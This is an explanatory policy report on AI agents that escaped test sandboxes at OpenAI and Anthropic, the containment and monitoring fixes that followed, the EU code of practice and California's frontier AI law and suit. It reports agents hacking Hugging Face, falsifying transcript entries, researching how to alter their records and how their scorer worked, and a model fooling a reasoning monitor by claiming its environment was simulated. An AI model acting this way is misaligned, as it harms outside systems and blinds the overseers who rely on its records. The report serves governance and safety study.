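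Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases and no coordination between agents. OpenAI's agents did coordinate and researched ways to alter the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale.

METR also disagreed with OpenAI's first account of why the agents attacked. OpenAI said in July that the agents had gone to Hugging Face to obtain test solutions, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag found by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check for this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

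The agents' motive affects which controls would help. A developer can protect answer keys by keeping them off the internet, but that would not deter agents that want to learn how they are being judged. Such agents also have a reason to falsify transcripts, which are among the main evidence that investigators use. METR's conclusion is limited because three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts.

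In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a commentary from the security company Sophos, McKerchar sees both companies' incidents mainly as failures of containment that long-established security practices could have prevented. Anthropic partly agrees, as it believes its four break-ins would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. A failure of containment explains this case less well, because the institute had given the model internet access on purpose.

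Other critics argue that OpenAI should have seen the attack coming. California argued this when it sued the company in November, the Los Angeles Times reported. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points to earlier signs, and OpenAI's technical report gives the dates. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to find the same kind of activity in an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again the next day.

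OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It adds that the managers handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. That explains why they decided to resume, but it is a weak defence against the claim that the break-ins were foreseeable, because other staff had already seen both the message board and the internet access. Better monitoring alone might not have been enough, because in June the alarm worked and the people who answered it let the run continue.

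OpenAI wrote in its September update, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, that it had first understood the attack mainly as a security issue but had since come to see it as the result of misaligned strategies for solving hard tasks. Both developers thus ended up with a similar explanation, that weak isolation let the agents out and a tendency to persist with a task almost regardless of the consequences made them dangerous once they were out.

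### How testing changed and who checks it

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. Before restarting them, it added a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

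- run cyber tests without internet access by default, and verify the isolation before each evaluation;
- first have the model try to escape under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds;
- confirm that the task can be solved;
- state the permitted targets and actions, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment;
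- monitor each run live, and end it if the model leaves the permitted scope.

The rule about solvable tasks addresses one cause of the incidents at both companies, where agents looked elsewhere when they could not complete the exercise as designed. The rule about phrasing is meant to prevent false statements in the prompt from giving the model a reason to treat real systems as fake.

After the October findings, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm their security and monitoring, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). Clearer prompts might have prevented some of those incidents, but customers give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so Anthropic also relies on training and classifiers. OpenAI said in August that it had removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research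 environment and added network controls meant to keep a single breach from opening a path to the internet. It later cut live internet access from frontier training.

Both companies also began to examine training more closely. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before that training and several public Claude models misbehaved less. This supports the view that rewarding cheating in training can produce reckless agents, though Anthropic does not think it was the only cause of the incidents.

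The new tests are safer, but their results can be hard to interpret. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the test doesn't show how they would behave on the real internet. Monitors have a related weakness. One that Anthropic designed to read a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because it too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Anthropic's monitors that block actions during a run caught the behaviour reliably.

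Outside reviews have so far focused more on what the agents did than on whether the companies' fixes work. METR's August investigation excluded OpenAI's planned fixes and its handling of the incident, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. Under an agreement with Anthropic announced in September, METR's investigators have access to staff and to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, initially for eight weeks. The assessors both companies brought in that autumn could examine the new controls if their terms allow it. Anthropic's rules for its testing partners depend on the partners' own commitments.

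METR has called for independent investigations that also trace the causes of such behaviour. The Decoder reports that investigators would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced it, whether the agents would have gone further under other conditions, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably remove the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it suggests narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

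## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and turned several steps of the company frameworks into legal duties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can do this. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. By early December it had demanded information from more than 30 developers but had not yet opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic over the break-ins by their agents.

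### From a description of risk to a legal class

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its range of tasks and uses. Because that range is hard to measure, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a simpler test. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. In exceptional cases, a model can qualify without meeting this test, or meet it and still not qualify. For example, a model that only transcribes speech doesn't qualify even if its training took 10^24 operations, because it performs only one task.

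A company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name is the model's provider, wherever the company is based. Providers must document each model, give information about it to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk. In law, this is a risk specific to the most advanced models that significantly affects the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they could harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through products built on a model.

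A model enters this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can designate a model below that threshold if it is equally capable or has an equal impact, but a small, dangerous model can remain outside the class until someone alerts the Commission.

Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power in advance, so a notification may be due before training starts. A provider can argue that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, but the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. Good safeguards don't count as a reason, because someone still has to maintain them if the underlying model is dangerous.

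### Signing the code or proving compliance another way

Independent experts drafted the code, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter concerns only providers of models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

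The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but none of the large Chinese developers. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, as the trade publication PPC Land reported in 2025.

Providers that refuse to sign the code still have the same legal duties. Signatories can demonstrate compliance by following the code, which the European Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed is adequate for this purpose. Other providers must choose their own methods and convince the Commission that they are adequate, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. During the first year, the Commission's AI Office treated signatories that had not yet fully implemented the code as acting in good faith. That leniency ended on 2 August 2026, although providers of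 models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

### The risks a signatory must assess

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out ten commitments on safety and security. The first requires each signatory to write a framework that describes how it assesses risks, which levels of risk call for stronger safeguards, and who is responsible. The signatory must also estimate when its models will pass the highest risk level they have reached so far. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy of the framework. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is partly meant to meet this requirement.

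The companies' own frameworks cover whichever risks each company selects, but every signatory must assess four risks named in the code:

- *chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm*, including making weapons easier for malicious people to obtain;
- *loss of control*, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- *cyber offence*, meaning large and sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure;
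- *harmful manipulation* of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

As a signatory, OpenAI has to assess harmful manipulation even though its own framework leaves persuasion out. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as major accidents, threats to democratic processes and concentration of power.

The code then lists possible sources of these risks. Some are capabilities, such as hacking, long-term planning or recognising a test. Others are propensities, or tendencies, such as colluding with other models or acting without regard for the law. The rest concern a model's surroundings, including its tools, the level of human oversight and the number of users, so the code can treat a model as riskier even if its capabilities have not grown.

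### Evaluation and the decision to proceed

Signatories must estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, using evaluations and other evidence such as past incidents. Testers must be as skilled as the people who might misuse the model, and must give the model the tools it is likely to have in real products. They also need enough time, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

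Independent outsiders must normally evaluate the model as well. A signatory can go ahead without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Once the model is on the market, the signatory must also give outside researchers free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards. It generally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. The code does not fully settle who counts as qualified and independent. The AI Office held a workshop on this question, which is described in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

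The signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four named risks, it must define measurable risk levels based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must add a safety margin in case testers missed a capability, the model improves or a safeguard fails. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must reduce it before continuing to develop, sell or use the model. This may mean restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market.

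This rule resembles the pause that Anthropic, which has signed the code, dropped from its policy in February 2026. But each company defines "acceptable" for itself. The main difference from a purely voluntary framework is that a regulator can demand the company's reasoning and challenge it.

### Safeguards, security and the model report

The code requires safeguards to withstand attempts to get around them, including by fine-tuning. It gives examples of safeguards, such as filters, refusal training and gradual release, but does not prescribe particular ones.

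Each signatory must specify which attackers its security measures are meant to stop. These must include insiders and a group of about ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to €1 million, but the signatory has to include state-backed attackers only if it expects them. A model doesn't need this protection if it is less capable than one that anyone can download.

The code counts AI models among possible insider threats and requires sandboxes that make it harder for a model to copy its own weights elsewhere. These security rules aim to prevent theft or unauthorised release of the model, so a company could concentrate on the ways weights might get out and pay less attention to an agent that attacks someone else's computers.

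Before putting a model on the market, the signatory sends the AI Office a model report, which is its main evidence. The report explains why the remaining risk is acceptable and what could invalidate that reasoning. It includes the evaluation results and at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see what the model did. The AI Office may let a signatory acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the signatory first sends a shorter version.

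The AI Office gets the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The public gets only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Officials may therefore see the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment, while outside researchers might not.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The deadline for a first report depends on the kind of harm. It runs from the moment the company becomes aware that its model was involved, directly or indirectly.

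| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| **Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure** | 2 days |
| **Serious cybersecurity breach**, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| **Death of a person** | 10 days |
| **Serious harm to health, property or the environment**, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the company is doing about it. The company can submit its analysis of the causes later, which is sensible because early explanations can change, as Anthropic's explanation of its break-ins did after six weeks. The company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

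On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, so the five-day rule would have required a report by 25 July. OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. But 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the law, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post.

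The deadlines start only when a company finds an incident, so a company that reviews few of its records will rarely miss a deadline. For Anthropic's earliest break-in, the five days would have started about seven months after the event, when Anthropic found it. The code partly addresses this weakness by requiring signatories to look for incidents, for example in user feedback, police reports and the press, but these sources are unlikely to reveal a break-in that the victims haven't noticed.

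### Which changes require a new report

The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run, the main round of training that gives it general abilities. Everything the provider later builds on that run, including updates, legally counts as the same model. Signatories must assess risk throughout the lifecycle, with quick tests at points they choose in advance, such as a date, an amount of training or a new group of users.

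A signatory must redo the full assessment and update the model report when it has reason to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. The code gives five kinds of example:

- a condition that the signatory had listed as a possible reason for reassessment has occurred;
- the model's capabilities, propensities or tools have changed materially, or will soon;
- people are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways;
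- the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss;
- new evidence suggests that the earlier assessment was materially wrong.

If the signatory changes the model deliberately, it must finish the assessment and the updated report before customers get the new version. For other events, such as an incident, the signatory has "a reasonable amount of time". It must give the AI Office the update within five business days of approving it internally. The signatory must also update reports on its most capable models every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model is due within a month.

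These rules cover more changes than OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's, which usually call for a full reassessment only when a model becomes more capable. If a developer gives an existing model a web browser, or retrains it in a way that makes it more deceptive, the change can require a new report even if every capability score stays the same. But the signatory judges whether a change is material, and a company that doesn't test for deception after a small update may have no reason to believe that anything changed.

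A signatory can skip some of this work if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The signatory must not foresee any materially different way for harm to occur, and the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference, such as a new tool or a weaker filter, that could materially raise the risk. The signatory makes this comparison separately for each risk.

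A smaller, cheaper version of an existing chatbot might qualify. The developer would then not need outside evaluators. If the version qualified for every risk, the developer would not need six-monthly updates either. The version would not qualify if it could run code and the original could not.

A model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as the reference even if it never had a full assessment under the code, provided the signatory knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. If the reference model later proves unsafe, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the parts of the newer model's assessment that it skipped. The newer model may stay on the market during that time, even though its assessment relies on a comparison with an unsafe model.

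### When modifying a model makes a company its provider

The Commission treats a company that modifies another provider's model as a new provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the additional training uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

If a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, the one-third threshold is 1 × 10^25. A software firm that retrains the model would become a provider if it used 1.2 × 10^25 operations (two-fifths of the original amount), but not if it used 6 × 10^24 (a fifth).

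Developers often keep their compute figures secret. If the firm cannot find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, it must use a substitute limit of a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The 6 × 10^24 operations that were below the original limit are almost twice the substitute, so the same work makes the firm a provider. For a model without systemic risk, the substitute limit is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

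A firm that becomes a provider by modifying an existing model normally has to document only its changes and the data it used. But if the original model had systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too. The firm must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, manage its risks and report incidents.

Very few companies will reach the limit. If the building-supplies wholesaler fine-tuned the same model on its old invoices with 10^21 operations, it would use 1/30,000 of the compute used to train the original model. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently qualify and says the rule is mainly for the future.

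Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's behaviour, as the models tuned to sound warm showed. The Commission reasons, however, that the original provider can foresee the effects of small modifications but not of very large ones. The code therefore requires the original provider to test whether its safeguards survive fine-tuning. That division of responsibility works for predictable attacks on the safeguards but less well for side effects that nobody expects.

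It can also be unclear who made the change when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service, because the developer may keep control of the weights. The Commission decides such cases individually and treats that control as an important factor.

### Whether the law reaches agents

The Act has separate rules for models and for AI systems, which are the products built from models. An agent is a system, but the code's safety chapter covers only models. Neither the code nor the Commission's 2025 guidelines has a section on agents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026, members of the Advisory Forum, which advises on the Act, were still discussing agents as a possible topic for future work.

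There is still a good case that the existing rules cover agents. A signatory must consider the software around its model and test the model with the tools it is likely to have. The code lists autonomy, tool use and interactions with other models as sources of risk, and it suggests a way to identify agents to one another as a safeguard. If a developer builds its own model into an agent and sells the agent, the duties for the model apply alongside those for the system.

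The case is weaker for agents that customers assemble. The model's developer can assess the uses it foresees, but the wholesaler decides whether its agent can pay into an unconfirmed account. The wholesaler is not the model's provider, and a diverted payment is too small to be a systemic risk. The Act's strictest rules for systems cover high-risk uses, which probably do not include paying invoices. Those rules also depend largely on national authorities, and by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point was. The law therefore deals better with catastrophic risks from agents than with ordinary losses from badly chosen permissions.

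The Act may not cover agents that are still being tested. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports lawyers' argument that this exemption puts testing outside the Act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also questions whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

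People familiar with the Commission's work take a different view, telling Bloomberg that the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's guidelines give this view some support, because they require risk assessment from the pre-training run onwards. They also treat internal use as putting a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others.

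The two positions are easiest to reconcile for a model that eventually goes on sale, because its tests then count as part of the lifecycle that the law covers. On that reading, the Commission could examine Anthropic's January break-in, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, more easily than the attack on Hugging Face, which came mostly from a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The prototype's legal status may depend largely on how OpenAI built it. If it came from the same pre-training run as a model that OpenAI sells in Europe, the guidelines suggest that the two count as one model. Otherwise, a developer might have fewer duties for a dangerous model that it keeps to itself than for a safer one that it sells. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

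### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand documents, test models itself, order a provider to reduce a risk and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in late July. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models.

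The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that more than 30 providers received requests. Some concerned safety, and others concerned copyright and transparency. The safety questions covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

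A Commission spokesperson said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the break-ins, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

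On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

The EU has amended the Act through a package of changes called the AI Omnibus, which postpones the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and for high-risk systems inside regulated products to August 2028. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content depicting people without their consent. The Commission's new powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule, but the rules for high-risk systems, including any agents that fall under them, will apply later than planned.

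In an open letter in November, The Future Society and other civil society groups urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to removing models from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, such as their compute use and test results, and called on the EU to build the capacity to check these claims. The AI Office has begun to explore embedded evaluations as one way to do this. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on using them for models with systemic risk.

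## California's frontier AI law and the proposals for federal rules

The United States has no federal law written for frontier models, so the binding rules come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, but they decide what the framework requires. In November 2026, after the break-ins by AI agents, California's attorney general sued OpenAI under older laws, and the governor proposed that California set the standards itself. At the federal level, six companies have signed a voluntary commitment, and members of Congress have drafted bills that range from government evaluations to a ban on superintelligence.

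### Whom the law covers and what they must do

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would normally face the EU's strictest duties but would not be a frontier model in California. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original training run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has made a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

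A company that trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Duty | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Framework** | None. | Write, publish and follow one, and review it at least once a year. |
| **Transparency report**, due by the release of a new or substantially modified model | Give basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions. | Also summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. |
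| **Internal use** | None. | Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally every three months. |
| **Incidents** | Report within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. | The same. |
| **Public statements** | Do not mislead people about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. | Also do not mislead people about compliance with the framework. |
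| **Whistleblowers** | Do not silence or punish them. | Also provide an anonymous internal channel. |
| **Fines under the Act** | None. | Up to $1 million per violation. |

Only the attorney general can seek the fines. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum for one violation is $1 million, whereas the EU could fine the same company up to $300 million. A start-up with wealthy investors and few customers could train one of the world's strongest models and have only the lighter duties, and the Act sets no fine for ignoring them.

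The compute threshold can miss dangerous models because, as the Frontier Model Forum described, better algorithms can make a model dangerous with less training. The legislators acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day need rules too. They told the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions.

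### Autonomous conduct and loss of control

The Act covers catastrophic risk, which it defines by both scale and cause. The developer's work on a model must create a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. In that incident, the model must do at least one of three things:

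- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The clauses on autonomous conduct and loss of control matter most for agents, because neither requires a malicious user. The definition also covers developing, storing and using a model, so a risk can count before the model goes on sale. It is less clear whether EU law covers a prototype that nobody sells. California's threshold for harm is much lower than OpenAI's.

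A developer may disregard the risk from information only if people can already find it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot would give the same one. This prevents the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum described.

The duty to report incidents is narrower than the definition of risk. A "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

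- theft of, tampering with or other unauthorised access to model weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control that causes death or injury;
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The last of these does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

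The cyberattack on Hugging Face was autonomous, but no one has reported deaths or losses near $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could plausibly apply. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified entries in their transcripts, and the benchmark was designed to measure hacking rather than deception of OpenAI. The state would still have to show that the behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk and that the prototype had passed 10^26 operations. An agent can therefore break into another company's servers without clearly triggering California's reporting duty. Under the EU's code, a serious cybersecurity breach calls for a report within five days.

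### A company's own promises as the standard

A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that follow from them, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the response to incidents. It must also cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. These subjects closely match the steps in the voluntary frameworks.

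The Act requires a developer to comply with whatever it has published, but does not specify how high a threshold should be or which safeguard is good enough. Suppose one developer promises to repeat its biological-weapons tests within 30 days of any major update, and another promises to repeat them "as appropriate". If both take 60 days, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. The Act makes precise promises enforceable, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise against them.

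A developer can also change the promises in its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. A developer that had promised to pause at a certain threshold could drop the promise, as Anthropic did with its voluntary policy in February 2026, and still comply with the Act by explaining why. The public would at least learn of the change quickly, and regulators could use the explanation as evidence if it proved false.

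The Act also lets each developer choose its own test for whether a modified model has changed enough to need a new transparency report, and the developer explains that test in its framework. The EU's code, by contrast, lists events that should prompt a new assessment. A test that considers only gains in ability would have the same gap as OpenAI's own rule.

An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have imposed more direct controls, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. *California's SB 53*, an explanation by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, lists the requirements that were missing when the legislation returned the following year as SB 53. SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety protocols and a means of full shutdown before training began, to undergo annual outside audits, and to report incidents within 72 hours. Fines would have been linked to the cost of a model's computing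 power. Critics had called the shutdown rule technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

Whistleblower protection partly makes up for the lack of inspections, because employees may be the only people who know that a company has broken a promise. An employee has to show that speaking up was, more likely than not, a contributing factor in the company's action against them. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

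The whistleblower protection covers few people, however. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed it to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer with other duties who notices a missing safeguard has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The special protection would also exclude outside contractors, such as those who used Claude for eleven months without its biological-weapons filters.

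### What the first year has shown

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the basic design of SB 53. Governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. It leaves companies to design their own risk management, since they have most of the expertise, and relies on public bodies to check what they report.

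The Act's effects have so far been hard to verify. The leading developers already had frameworks when it took effect, and it gives no official the power to test a model. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from California's public-records law. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives them, doesn't have to publish even an anonymised overview of incidents until 2027. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many incidents companies reported in the first year, or whether any report led to a safer model.

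Singer and colleagues want California to build up the system of evaluators and assessors, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research. They also identify decisions officials still have to make, such as how detailed frameworks must be and which incident reports to prioritize. Some of the report's writers have since moved to Anthropic or the Office of Emergency Services, so they know the system well but are not all independent of it.

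California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recently signed one law that creates a framework for independent organisations to verify AI systems and another that sets up a state register of AI auditors. On 18 November 2026 he released recommendations that go much further. Under these recommendations, set out in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would write baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

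Two years after Newsom's veto, the shutdown rule and compulsory outside checks are back under discussion. When he announced the plan, Newsom accused the Trump administration of letting AI companies regulate themselves. A milder form of that criticism applies to SB 53, because it lets the companies write the standards. ARI, an advocacy group, points out another gap in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), which argues that transparency and verification may be too slow if officials learn that a catastrophe is imminent, and that government experts need legal powers to respond.

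Other states have copied the general approach. New York's RAISE Act differs from SB 53 mainly in its deadlines and oversight. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services would oversee them, and fines for repeat violations could reach $3 million. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with such a law.

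### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards out of experimental models it knew were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and attributes it to a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

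Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls while failing to follow its own internal policies. According to the complaint, the company has admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, also reports an allegation that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

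OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He cited the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its continuing work with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This is a fair answer to the suggestion that OpenAI is uniquely careless, but it doesn't address whether the company should have acted on the escapes its own staff had noticed in May and June.

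The choice of law affects what California can win. Under SB 53, Bonta could seek at most $1 million for each violation. In this suit, he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers unsafe. The older laws also don't require 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. But a court will have to decide whether "public nuisance" covers the testing of AI models.

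OpenAI faces a private class action over the same attack, under a California law against computer fraud. Such suits can pressure companies to test more safely without a new regulator, but only after someone has been harmed.

### The White House's voluntary commitment

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI then signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump published it under the title White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) also use in *AISN #83*.

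The commitment is based on the assumption that the main danger is weak controls inside the companies. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that each signatory agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and to give its oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking into other systems. Outside auditors are to assess these controls, and an independent board committee is to review reports on them.

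The outside audits go beyond SB 53, which only requires a company to describe how it uses third parties. But the White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump described the agreement as "morally binding". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a start. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was also fairly positive. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it a step forward in many ways but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

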